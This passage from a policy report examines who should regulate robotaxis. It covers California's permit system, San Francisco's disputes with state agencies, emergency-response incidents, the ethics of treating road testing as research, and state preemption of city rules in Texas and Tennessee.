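To test the siting predictions, a researcher could compare the people living near each depot with those living near other lots that had suitable zoning, size and power supply. The radius would have to be much smaller than in the waste studies. Tens of thousands of people live within a mile of the Broadway lots, so the few dozen who lose sleep would barely affect the average. A radius of a few hundred feet might be closer to the distance the noise carries.

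The approach Boeing's team used for drivers would also work for fleet routes, by comparing the miles a fleet travels through each tract with the rides that tract's residents take. However, companies have kept some of the necessary trip data confidential. A fleet that follows the fastest roads will probably repeat much of the existing traffic pattern, since the freeways are already there. A company that avoids streets where people complain would add a new inequality.

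The comparison with waste sites and highways has limits. Electric robotaxis emit no exhaust, although their tires and brakes still release fine particles. Contaminated soil can remain dangerous for decades, but the main harm at the Broadway lots is lost sleep, which would end if the overnight work stopped. The drone noise in College Station likewise ended when Amazon left.

A freeway also keeps traffic on the same path for generations, while a fleet's routes can change overnight, as California's freeway order showed. This makes an unfair route much easier to correct than a badly placed freeway. An unfair route is also easier to create, because a company can move its cars from a street where people complain to one where they don't, without construction or a public hearing.

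## San Francisco and the California permit system

San Francisco has had robotaxis longer than almost any other city, but their permits have always come from two state agencies rather than the city. The city has sent both agencies records of robotaxis blocking fire engines, protested their decisions and sued one of the agencies.

### Two permits and the city's part in each

A robotaxi company in California first needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. The company must state where and in what conditions it designed the cars to drive. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of a crash or injury. The company must apply again before expanding its service area.

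To charge passengers, the company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains this step. The commission leaves road safety to the DMV and focuses on passengers. It requires a safety plan that covers, for example, how a rider can reach staff during a trip and how a blind rider can find the right car. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, but for later expansions, staff only check that the updated plan meets rules the commission set in 2020.

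A city has a small, indirect role in the DMV permit. The company must certify that its cars can follow local traffic rules as well as state law, so a city's ordinary rules on stopping and turning still apply. At the commission, anyone, including a city, may file a written protest within 20 days. The protester can argue that an application contains errors or breaks the commission's rules, but not that the rules are bad policy.

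San Diego's public transit agency ran into that limit in 2026. It protested against Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that the service would hurt the taxi trade, and that local governments should have a say. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals, including groups for blind people and cyclists, wrote in support of the expansion. The staff approved it on August 14, ruling that the agency's points were outside their authority. They referred road safety to the DMV and local control to a separate rulemaking. The staff had to read the protest but could not act on it, which makes this a weak form of consultation.

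San Francisco has more power over land it owns. Its airport approved Waymo's passenger service in January 2026, after a pilot that began in September 2025 (SFO, 2026). The city could insist on a trial there and stop if it went badly, which it has no power to do on an ordinary street.

### The August 2023 vote

Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of neighboring San Mateo County. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, and two other city bodies filed a protest in January 2023, but wrote that they "do not oppose" commercial service by Waymo and credited the company with seeking the city's views.

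They objected to how much the approval would allow. In later comments, SFMTA warned that Waymo could then add cars, hours and territory with no further input from the commission, the city or the public. SFMTA was right about the cars, because the permit did not limit their number. The commission's staff has still reviewed larger service areas, but only with the same narrow check as in San Diego.

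On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides. The vote was 3-1, with one commissioner not voting, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Both companies could already carry passengers without a driver at any hour, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

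That mattered because a company that can't charge fares has little reason to run a large fleet. San Francisco expected several thousand more driverless cars and asked the commission to pause the approvals. The city argued that the commission should have tied growth to how well the cars performed, which amounts to asking for conditions rather than a veto. It also argued that the commission should have studied the environmental effects first.

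### Blocked fire engines and the Cruise crash

The city's strongest evidence came from its fire department, which reported at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which driverless cars interfered with an emergency response or hindered firefighters' work. The figure appears in *SB 915* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a bill on local control.

That is about six incidents a month. The department now receives about 507 calls on an average day. At that rate, 85 incidents would be about one for every 2,500 calls, so nearly all responses were unaffected. But the total doesn't show how long each delay lasted, and even a short delay can be serious at a fire. The total is also probably too low, because crews at an emergency have more urgent work than documenting a stopped car.

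The state's own reports could not fill the gap. The DMV required companies with a testing permit to report collisions and cases where the automated system disengaged, but it did not require this of companies that had moved to full service under a deployment permit.

In October 2023 a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Cruise car stopped after the crash but then drove over her, according to the committee. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks later, after learning that the company had shown it only part of the video. Cruise's parent company, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

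In 2023 the DMV took Cruise's entire fleet off the road, which defenders of state control can cite in support. It acted because of a serious injury and a withheld recording, after months of blocked streets had not led it to suspend the permit. According to the committee's analysis, the DMV had also left the permit in place after a June 2022 crash involving a Cruise car that injured two people. Police mostly blamed the other driver, but Cruise recalled 80 vehicles. The DMV later approved longer hours and higher speeds.

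### Why the city lost in court

In December 2023 San Francisco asked the state Court of Appeal to overturn Waymo's permit. The city argued that the commission had ignored evidence of unsafe driving and neglected its duty to promote public safety. The insurance trade group NAMIC reported a separate petition to the California Supreme Court, on the ground that the commission had broken the law by refusing to review environmental effects. Neither case stopped the service, and the Court of Appeal ruled against the city on January 14, 2025.

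The court deferred heavily to the commission and, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, would reverse its decision only if "no reasonable person" could have reached it. The city mainly complained that the commission had considered the safety of passengers but not of everyone else. The judges found the commission's approach reasonable because the DMV was responsible for road safety and knew far more about it.

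The judges also accepted the finding that Waymo had a good safety record, since its incidents were few and fairly minor. The city had offered a figure suggesting that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, but the judges rejected it because it extrapolated from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025). Waymo's later results, over far more miles, suggest they were right to doubt it.

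The ruling was less helpful on harms other than crashes. If one agency handles dangerous driving and the other handles passengers, neither is clearly responsible when an empty robotaxi blocks a bus.

The judges also noted that nobody had challenged the commission's 2020 decision, which set the rules for paid driverless service. San Francisco had little evidence in 2020 of what a large fleet would do, and by the time it had that evidence in 2023, the commission treated the policy as settled. The commission gave San Diego's transit agency the same answer three years later. It opened a new rulemaking in August 2025, which gives cities another chance to argue about the rules.

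### What 325 public comments can show

Residents could also write to the commission. In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) analyzed 325 comments sent between February 2020 and August 2023 about paid robotaxi service in San Francisco. Most seemed to come from people who encountered the cars on the street, and few mentioned having ridden in one.

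Nordhoff, a researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, first read the comments and sorted them into themes. Software then checked all 2,283 sentences and counted a sentence toward a theme if it contained at least two of that theme's keywords. The most common themes, with 76 sentences each, were near misses and other conflicts, and the lack of a driver to make eye contact with. Traffic had 52, poor access for disabled people 51 and privacy 42.

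Another 25 sentences fell under "public engagement". Some commenters called themselves guinea pigs or lab rats. One wrote, "We did not consent to this", and complained of "being experimented on by corporations". Another said that if the cars ever became safe, the companies would keep the profits and the people who had borne the risk would get nothing.

The counts are much weaker evidence than the comments. The themes total 422 sentences, so the software left at least four-fifths of the text unclassified. It found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes five people who described it. It found one sentence praising the cars' safety, although the paper quotes eight such comments. The keywords for public engagement include "oppose", "rich" and "corporations", so a sentence could count without mentioning consent. The figure of 25 therefore can't show how many people felt experimented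 on.

The comments also can't show what share of the city objected, because the commenters chose to take part, as did the signers of Chicago's petition against delivery robots. Nordhoff adds that later commenters could read earlier comments and may have followed them. The study also had no data on the commenters' age or income.

Comments like these are better for identifying the kinds of harm a regulator should look for. One person described sitting for 20 minutes on a number 44 bus behind a stopped robotaxi while the bus driver let elderly and disabled passengers off. The transit agency could check that account against its records, and if it is true, the incident matters however few people wrote in. But no safety record can resolve the complaint about consent, because someone who objects to not having been asked would still object if the cars proved to be very safe.

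### How opinion changed

Polls of voters give a better idea of how common each view was. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the local political advocacy group GrowSF, reports support for allowing driverless passenger service in San Francisco. In September 2023, 44 percent supported it and 51 percent opposed it. In July 2025, 67 percent of the 802 voters polled supported it and 29 percent opposed it. The first poll was taken a month after the commission's vote, when both companies were already carrying passengers, so it is only a rough measure of opinion before paid service.

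A change of 23 points is far too large to be sampling error. GrowSF credits familiarity and Waymo's performance, and may well be right. But Cruise, the company behind the worst crash, also left the streets between the two polls, and the results can't separate the effect of its departure from the effects GrowSF describes.

In a San Francisco Chronicle poll from May 2026, republished by Mass Transit, 42 percent of 1,077 registered voters considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings. The 42 percent can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 67 percent, because the question was different and offered a middle answer. Progressives leaned slightly against the cars, while moderates favored them by 54 percent to 10 percent.

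Neither poll appears to have included a question about who should decide. A voter can enjoy riding in a Waymo and still want the city to be able to limit the fleet. A citywide sample of this size would also include hardly anyone who lives next to a depot.

The polls raise a problem for local vetoes. If San Francisco had voted in September 2023, it might well have rejected a service that two-thirds of voters supported less than two years later. This is a good argument against letting an early majority ban the service permanently, but a weaker one against temporary limits, which a city could lift as the cars improved or people got used to them.

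### The power cut of December 2025

The outage of December 20, 2025 affected hundreds of robotaxis at once. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area that afternoon and evening, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car on average. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats these figures, which come from Waymo.

In 96 percent of cases the car moved again without being retrieved, but someone had to retrieve it in as many as 64 cases. One car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and a third was in the way at the electrical substation where the outage had started. A city bus or streetcar was stuck for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted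 the company directly.

The city did not blame Waymo for all of the disruption. Its 911 center received about 40 percent more calls than usual, most of which were unrelated to robotaxis, and the agency said it was hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

The city also had very little information. Its records contained 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, while Waymo's data contained 1,593 stoppages. Waymo had given the commission details of the stoppages but claimed confidentiality, so the city could not see where the cars had stopped or for how long. Without those details, its planners can't tell whether the cars tend to stall near fire stations or on the routes people would use in an evacuation.

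More robotaxi jams followed on July 4, 2026. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that some in the city were starting to sour on the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the local economy, that month backed a bill in Congress on how driverless cars deal with first responders.

### Tickets, exclusion zones and SB 1246

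California had meanwhile begun to close some of the gaps in its rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025) describes a 2024 act meant to fix this. The DMV put the act into effect with new rules in April 2026.

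Police can now cite the company. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is how officials use the record. Tickets from local police could have a real effect if the DMV considered them when deciding on permits.

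A quick answer on the phone would have helped the dispatchers in December, if the person answering could get the car moved. An exclusion zone might have done less, because telling companies to stay away doesn't move a car that has already stalled. During the outage, the city twice told companies to avoid the area around a fire, and minutes later a Waymo car was blocking the street nearby.

The governor signed SB 1246, state senator Dave Cortese's bill on stalled cars, in September 2026. It takes effect in July 2028, two and a half years after the outage. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies will have to let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely, send a local technician on request, and tell cities when an outage affects their fleet. A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency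 vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

The largest fine would not apply during the first 30 minutes, which is a long time for an ambulance to wait. In the December case, city staff first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and were still asking when help would come at 5:55, 27 minutes later and still within that period.

The League of California Cities backed the bill. Its lobbyist argued that taxpayers should not have to pay for moving stalled cars (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). The free-market Reason Foundation objected that the bill would restart a two-year reform process and replace performance standards with rigid rules (*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, 2026). The objection to rigid rules has some force against the requirement that remote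 drivers hold American licenses, which dictates a method rather than a result, but much less against a time limit for clearing the road.

Cities can take legal action against companies that break the new state law, but they still can't set terms of their own.

### The 2024 bill and the case for keeping power in Sacramento

Cortese had earlier tried to give cities that power. His 2024 bill, SB 915, would have let any city of at least 250,000 people use an ordinance to cap the number of robotaxis and driverless delivery vehicles, restrict their hours, set maximum fares and fine companies for traffic violations or obstruction. A smaller neighboring city could have adopted much the same rules, but no city could have banned vehicles that operated safely.

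The Senate passed the bill 26-9. In June 2024, staff for the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing almost all of the local powers, and Cortese shelved the bill. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Oakland and the firefighters' union had supported it, while Waymo, Tesla and Uber had opposed it. Among disability groups, Disability Rights California was in favor and the National Federation of the Blind of California was against.

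The companies mainly argued that rules could differ from one city to the next. Jeff Farrah, who heads their trade association, told Government Technology that this would make it difficult to operate in the state. Waymo made the same argument against San Diego's protest, and noted that in 2020 the commission had declined to give cities a veto in order to avoid differing local rules. The industry also argued that state regulators had a decade of experience that a city council would lack.

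The patchwork argument is strongest against caps. Los Angeles and neighboring Long Beach are both large enough to have set their own caps under SB 915, and a car carrying someone from one to the other might have counted against both. Rules about how a car drives can vary more easily between cities, since its software already has to follow different speed limits on different streets. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant and enthusiast for the technology, told the Chronicle that officials can give a company a rule and "the robots will just obey it". If so, local rules should be easier to apply to robotaxis than to human drivers.

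The committee's analysis acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about both state agencies but argued against taxi-style regulation. Riders see the fare in an app before they book, so they have less need for a legal maximum. A citywide cap would also remove cars from uncongested areas, so a charge for driving in busy areas would be a better way to reduce congestion. That is a good argument, although a California city generally needs the state's permission to impose such a charge.

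The analysis said that cities limit taxi hours to prevent driver fatigue, and that robotaxis don't get tired. It did not consider residents, such as the tired people living near Santa Monica's depot, who would benefit from a limit on night work. The analysis also warned that cities might use unlimited fines to raise money. The Legislature could have addressed that concern by capping the fines.

### San Diego's resolution

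On September 14, 2026, two weeks after Waymo began carrying public riders in San Diego, the city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). That would let cities ban the cars, which SB 915 would have prohibited.

KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that two council members, Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert, campaigned for a slower rollout alongside transportation workers and labor leaders. The transit agency that had protested to the commission also regulates the city's taxis. Some of the pressure for local control therefore came from people worried about competition and jobs, and a city might protect those interests at the expense of riders. That doesn't make the agency's concern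 about blocked trolleys less valid.

*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transportation officials renewed their call for local control in November, after the state's freeway order and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. The council's resolution has no legal force, and cities can get the power the council wants only if the state grants it.

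## The proposal to treat road testing as research on the public

Some San Francisco residents called themselves guinea pigs, and a few researchers think the comparison is close to literally true. A hospital must normally ask patients before trying a new device on them, but a company can test a new driving system on a public street without asking the people who use the street.

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, turn this comparison into an argument for protecting the public. It has three premises and a conclusion:

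1. Testing a driverless car on public streets is research.
2. The research puts people at risk who have not agreed to take part.
3. Researchers owe certain protections to the people they put at risk.
4. A company that tests driverless cars therefore owes those protections to people on the street.

### Whether a robotaxi service counts as research

The Common Rule, the main American regulation for federally funded research on people, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge." Goedicke and colleagues argue that road tests fit this definition. Companies need the tests because simulations leave too much out. For example, one Google car encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. Most of these companies pay for their own tests, so the Common Rule doesn't legally bind them, and Goedicke and colleagues use it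 as an ethical guide rather than as binding law.

The argument that road testing is research is more convincing if it rests on the simple fact that the company exposes people to risk partly in order to learn. If research had to add to general knowledge, a company could reply that it is only improving a product and keeps the results to itself. It could then escape its duties to the public by being secretive.

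It is harder to call a service with paying riders a test. Regulators stop treating a drug as experimental once they approve it, and Waymo has moved beyond California's testing permit to full deployment. But testing and deployment can overlap. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, point out that Tesla still labeled many of its automated driving features "beta", or unfinished, years after customers began using them. Waymo was still learning in 2025 how its cars would cope with a large power cut. It makes the most sense to treat driving on public roads as research when the company or the type of road is new, and the least sense when an established service runs on familiar streets.

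### Three protections borrowed from medicine

It is hard to deny that road tests put people at risk without their agreement. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road, the first time such a car had killed a pedestrian. It is harder to say which protections a company owes people like her. Millar and Heppner, philosophers at the University of Ottawa, propose informed consent, a standard of care and reporting of harm.

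Informed consent would mean telling people about the test, its purpose and its risks, and giving them a real chance to opt out. A company could do most of this with marked cars and a public map of test routes, but it could hardly offer the opt-out. A patient can refuse an experimental drug without stopping others from taking it, but a pedestrian who refuses a robotaxi must either stay off the street or keep the car off it for everyone. Requiring each person's consent would therefore let anyone veto other people's travel. Millar and Heppner don't explain how to avoid this problem.

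The standard of care is much easier to apply. Medical researchers may not withhold the best proven treatment unless evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good. Uber had switched off its Volvo's factory-fitted collision detection and emergency braking to test its own software. That software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and neither it nor the distracted safety driver braked in time. The head of research at an insurance industry institute thought Volvo's system might have prevented her death. The standard of care would have required Uber to leave that system on until it could show that its own was as good.

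The same principle could set a stricter standard over time. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, a new rival whose cars are only as safe as human drivers arguably offers less than the best proven care. Requiring every company to match Waymo's safety record would protect pedestrians, but it would also make it harder for rivals to compete with Waymo.

Companies would have to report harms to regulators, as drug makers must report serious side effects. For robotaxis, the reports would need to cover blocked ambulances and near misses as well as injuries. Companies could also agree in advance to stop a test if harms passed a set level.

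### The emergency exception, step by step

Some medical research cannot wait for consent because the patient is unconscious and close to death. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule lets a review board approve such a study if the researchers consult the community and disclose their plans publicly. Goedicke and colleagues take this kind of exception as a model for road tests. The table applies its main steps, as set out in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, to a robotaxi company. (eCFR is the online edition of federal regulations.)

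| What the medical rule requires | What a robotaxi company would have to do |
|---|---|
| A review board approves the study, and a physician with no part in it agrees | Win approval from a board that includes an independent safety engineer |
| Patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Show that existing traffic is dangerous enough to justify the test |
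| Researchers cannot identify the patients in advance or get consent in time | Show that it cannot ask the people its cars will meet |
| Earlier studies suggest that the patients themselves could benefit | Show from simulations and closed tracks that people on the test streets could become safer |
| The study is impractical without the exception | Show that simulations and tracks cannot answer the remaining questions |
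| Researchers consult the communities where the study will take place | Meet residents of the test area before the cars arrive |
| Researchers disclose plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand | Publish the area, hours, number of cars and known failures |
| Researchers publish the results and the demographics of the patients | Publish crashes and blockages, along with who lives where they happened |
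| An independent committee monitors the data | Let outside experts see incidents as they occur |
| Researchers inform patients as soon as possible and let them withdraw | Tell people involved in a crash that they were part of a test |

Some of these steps would go well beyond what California requires. The demographic data would help show which neighborhoods bear the risk. Outsiders can't work that out from the public filings. The FDA also requires a separate application for each emergency study, not an amendment to an older one, while Waymo can expand its paid service in California by updating an existing plan. If a board rejects an emergency study on ethical grounds, the sponsor must tell the other boards that are considering a similar one. Under the same rule, a robotaxi company that failed to satisfy one city's board would have to tell the next city.

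The comparison is weakest on danger and benefit. A patient in cardiac arrest will probably die without treatment, but a healthy pedestrian would usually be fine without the road test. The pedestrian benefits only if the robotaxi replaces a more dangerous car. A company running its first road test would struggle to prove that, so a strict reading of the rule could block the tests needed to prove it.

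A less demanding exception might suit a fleet with a good record. According to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, the Common Rule lets a review board waive consent only for research with minimal risk. That means roughly no more risk than people face in daily life, including in traffic. A fleet that had proved safer than human drivers might qualify, but an untried prototype would not.

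Under the emergency exception, researchers must consult residents, but the review board decides whether the study goes ahead. Michigan State's manual therefore overstates residents' power when it describes the exception as one in which "in essence the community 'consents'". But the board can turn down a study because of what residents say, whereas California's staff had to set aside San Diego's main objections to Waymo as outside their authority.

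The emergency exception also doesn't justify failing to ask a depot's neighbors, because a company can easily identify the households next to its chargers, unlike the people who will cross a robotaxi's path. But charging cars at night is not much of an experiment, so a planning hearing is a more natural place to ask them than a research board.

### Human drivers do not ask either

Every driver puts strangers at risk without their consent. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if everyone exposed had to agree, anyone could stop anyone else from driving, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Because a right to refuse would ban all cars, it can't justify banning only driverless ones, so supporters of the research argument have to show that robotaxis differ from other cars.

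Taxi and delivery firms also make money by putting strangers at risk, so profit, the most obvious objection to road testing, is not unique to it. Goedicke and colleagues object more narrowly that the public bears the risk of a test while the company keeps most of the knowledge. This objection is better because it is specific to testing, and a company could meet it by sharing what it learns.

The risk is also partly new. People have a lifetime of experience with human drivers and can often make eye contact with them, but they have little idea when a robotaxi will freeze. One software flaw can also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent.

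Software can also shift risk from one group to another. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent in which a driverless car traveling between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Total risk falls, but over millions of miles small cars would have slightly more crashes. Goodall objects that this transfers risk "without anyone's consent". A human driver might do the same on one trip, but a company does it as a policy, which it could disclose and defend.

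Reciprocity is another possible difference. Drivers put each other at risk, and each gets to drive in return. The pedestrians a robotaxi company puts at risk pose no comparable risk to the company. But ordinary traffic is not fully reciprocal either, since children and blind people bear the risk of cars they can't drive. Robotaxis may offer a fairer exchange to blind people who can ride in them alone.

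Medical volunteers can leave a study at any time, but residents can leave a road test only by moving or by avoiding the streets where they live. A company therefore can't treat their continued presence on those streets as agreement to the test. Residents can't avoid human drivers either, so this problem isn't unique to robotaxis.

### When a fleet is safer than human drivers

If robotaxis injure fewer people than the cars they replace, they lower the risk even for people who object to them. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, go further and argue that human driving could become wrong. In their view, people must not put others at significantly higher risk when a safer way to travel is just as available, affordable and effective. They use a similar principle to explain why drunk driving is wrong. They would count even a 5 or 10 percent higher risk of death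 or serious injury as significant, and Waymo reports a far larger reduction in injury crashes.

Their argument applies to cars that never need human attention and are as easy to get and as useful as ordinary ones. Those conditions don't hold yet. Even Waymo serves only parts of some cities and doesn't use freeways for now. The argument also concerns how a person may travel, so it doesn't show that a company may park or charge a fleet wherever it likes. It does weaken one objection, because someone who drives can hardly claim a right to be free of a smaller risk than the one she imposes on others.

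Timing is a bigger problem for the safety argument, because much of the evidence that a fleet is safe comes from running it among the public. Suppose human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent American average. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its rate is lower than the human one with 95 percent confidence only when:

e^(−1.2*n*/100,000,000) ≤ 0.05

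Testing whether a system reduces fatal crashes requires about 250 million miles of driving. Waymo's safety comparison had covered only slightly more than that by June 2026. A large drop in injury crashes shows up after a few million miles because they are much more common than fatal ones. Still, the first people to share a street with a new system must rely on simulations and track tests for evidence of its safety.

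The safety argument is a good reason not to require each person's consent to a fleet with a proven safety record. It doesn't apply to a new company, which can't rely on Waymo's record, or to noise and blocked streets.

### Data as a return to the people exposed

Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share data as part of what they give the public in return for road testing, with more detail for more serious events. During normal driving, a company would share enough to show how its cars behave around other people. It could also give the city data such as pedestrian counts and the location of damaged pavement. When a safety driver had to take over, the company would describe the event in enough detail for rivals to recreate it and test their own software. After a collision, it would share as much as possible.

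Companies would have to report takeovers and collisions within one or two weeks. An independent body would manage the data, as the nonprofit MITRE does for American aviation safety. Other companies could then learn from one car's mistake without repeating it. The California reports that the researchers examined were far too vague for this. Many of Waymo's reports described only a movement "that was undesirable under the circumstances".

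Companies would probably object that the data are trade secrets. The paper responds that disclosure required by a regulator is lawful, but it takes more seriously the objection that the government would be taking property without paying. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. The paper proposes leaving out where trips start and end to protect riders' privacy. That is sensible for studying crashes, but residents would still not learn which neighborhoods get the rides.

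Shared data is also imperfect compensation for the people who happen to be on the test streets now and bear the risk. It mainly helps engineers, planners and future road users, and does little for someone injured by a test car.

The authors also see data as part of consent, arguing that approval by public authorities can partly stand in for each person's agreement if those authorities are properly informed. After the 2025 power cut, San Francisco could not see some of the details that Waymo gave the state commission about its stalled cars. Whether the community was properly informed therefore depends on whether "the community" means the city or the state.

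### The passer-by, the block, the city or the state

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. He rejects the usual test, in which a risk is acceptable if the total benefit outweighs it, because one person could then bear the risk for another's gain. He also rejects requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it, because that would stop nearly all traffic. He instead allows a risk only if it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which the person exposed gains overall.

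Anyone exposed to the risk has this right, including a passer-by from another town. It gives her a claim to fair treatment but not a vote. On Broadway in Santa Monica, it would not be enough for riders to gain more than the neighbors lose. The neighbors would also need a fair share of the benefits, which they might get if other districts put up with facilities that serve them. Hansson doesn't specify who should judge whether such an exchange is fair. Philosophers still disagree about what the right covers, and Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, writes of "a series of notorious puzzles".

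The all-affected principle gives people a say as well as a claim. *The All-Affected Principle*, by Fung and Gray, says that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, by Goodin, argues that living nearby matters only because neighbors tend to affect each other often and deeply. For a depot, the principle includes people on the block, or as far away as the noise carries. For a whole fleet, it also includes riders, people along the routes, and taxi drivers who live in other towns.

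The boundary can keep growing. If a company is choosing between two lots, both blocks have a stake, although only one will get the depot. Goodin used this kind of reasoning in 2007 to conclude that the ideal would be to "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes this and replies that a principle with no boundaries can't be used to draw them. In his later work, Goodin leaves purely local matters to local voters.

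Giving everyone an equal vote creates another problem. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people whose fate depends on the votes of a million unaffected people. Goodin's answer was that people with nothing at stake would vote randomly and cancel each other out. Robotaxi riders would not vote randomly, because each has a small interest in a shorter wait.

Votes could instead be weighted by how much a decision affects each person, an option Angell and Huseby consider in *The All Affected Principle*. Suppose 30 neighbors want a depot closed at night and 3,000 riders want it open. If each neighbor's vote counts 50 times as much as a rider's, the neighbors have 1,500 votes and lose. If it counts 150 times as much, they have 4,500 and win. The result depends on the weight, and people asked to state their own stakes would exaggerate, Goodin warns. He defends equal votes for governments that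 handle many subjects, because people with little at stake in one decision have more at stake in another. In a vote on a single depot, there are no other decisions to balance the stakes.

Lagerspetz concludes that being affected gives people a right to be consulted but not an equal share of power. He bases equal votes on citizenship, since an elected government's decisions are "made also in my name" even when they barely affect him. This limits the vote to the electorate, so a renter on Broadway who is a citizen has the same vote as someone across town, and a commuter from the next city has none.

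Requiring democratic authorization does not settle whether a city or a state should decide, because both have elected governments. California's elected legislature left robotaxi permits with two state agencies, and San Francisco's elected government protested. Goodin suggests that local governments should decide what they can handle well, and higher ones should take on what crosses boundaries or what local governments can't or won't do.

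By that test, the city would set a depot's hours and a larger government would set braking standards. The cars' behavior on the street falls in between, since a stalled car blocks one city's fire engine but may have driven through several cities that day. A state would need a further reason to control depot hours too, such as evidence that cities were refusing depots the whole region needed.

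## Texas, Tennessee and the argument for one statewide rule

Goodin would leave a decision to the city unless its effects cross the city's boundary or the city can't handle it well. The Texas and Tennessee legislatures instead removed almost all local control over driverless vehicles in 2017, years before either state had a large fleet.

### How a state removes a city's power

An American city has only the powers that its state grants or leaves it. Many larger cities have a home-rule charter, which lets them pass local laws without asking the state first, but the legislature can bar them from regulating a subject. Texas courts expect the legislature to state such a limit in unmistakably clear terms.

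A legislature can forbid local rules on a subject. It can also occupy the field, which means making state law the only law on that subject. A city rule then fails even if it doesn't contradict state law. Suppose state law doesn't cover where robotaxis may wait for passengers. A city could normally stop them from waiting on streets beside schools, but not if the state has occupied the field.

In Tennessee, no city may "prohibit or regulate" the use of a driverless vehicle that complies with the state's rules and the city's other laws, according to FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 55. Motor and Other Vehicles § 55-30-105*. Under *Tenn. Code § 55-30-108* (2017), the same chapter of state law "exclusively governs" driverless operation, including commercial use. Nashville's parking rules still apply to a robotaxi because they apply to every car, but a rule written only for robotaxis would have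 no force.

Texas's 2017 law, quoted in LegalFix's *Section 545.452. Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019), also put driverless vehicles under state law alone. It barred cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" related to the vehicles' operation.

In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* restored a regulatory power the state had given up. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill deleted the exclusivity clause and let state agencies regulate, as long as they don't discriminate against driverless vehicles. It kept the ban on city rules, so Austin and Dallas still can't set their own.

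The 2025 law also classes robotaxi companies as ride-hailing companies, so a second ban on city regulation applies to them. Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 2402.003* makes regulating ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state" and bars cities from taxing the service, requiring a permit or setting fares. Austin therefore couldn't copy the mileage tax that Washington, D.C., is considering. Airports may still set rules and charge a reasonable fee.

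Texas cities may have more room to regulate depots. Charging and cleaning parked cars is arguably a use of land rather than the operation of a vehicle, so a zoning rule on servicing hours might survive a legal challenge. But a company could point to the ban's broad wording, which covers any regulation "related to" operation.

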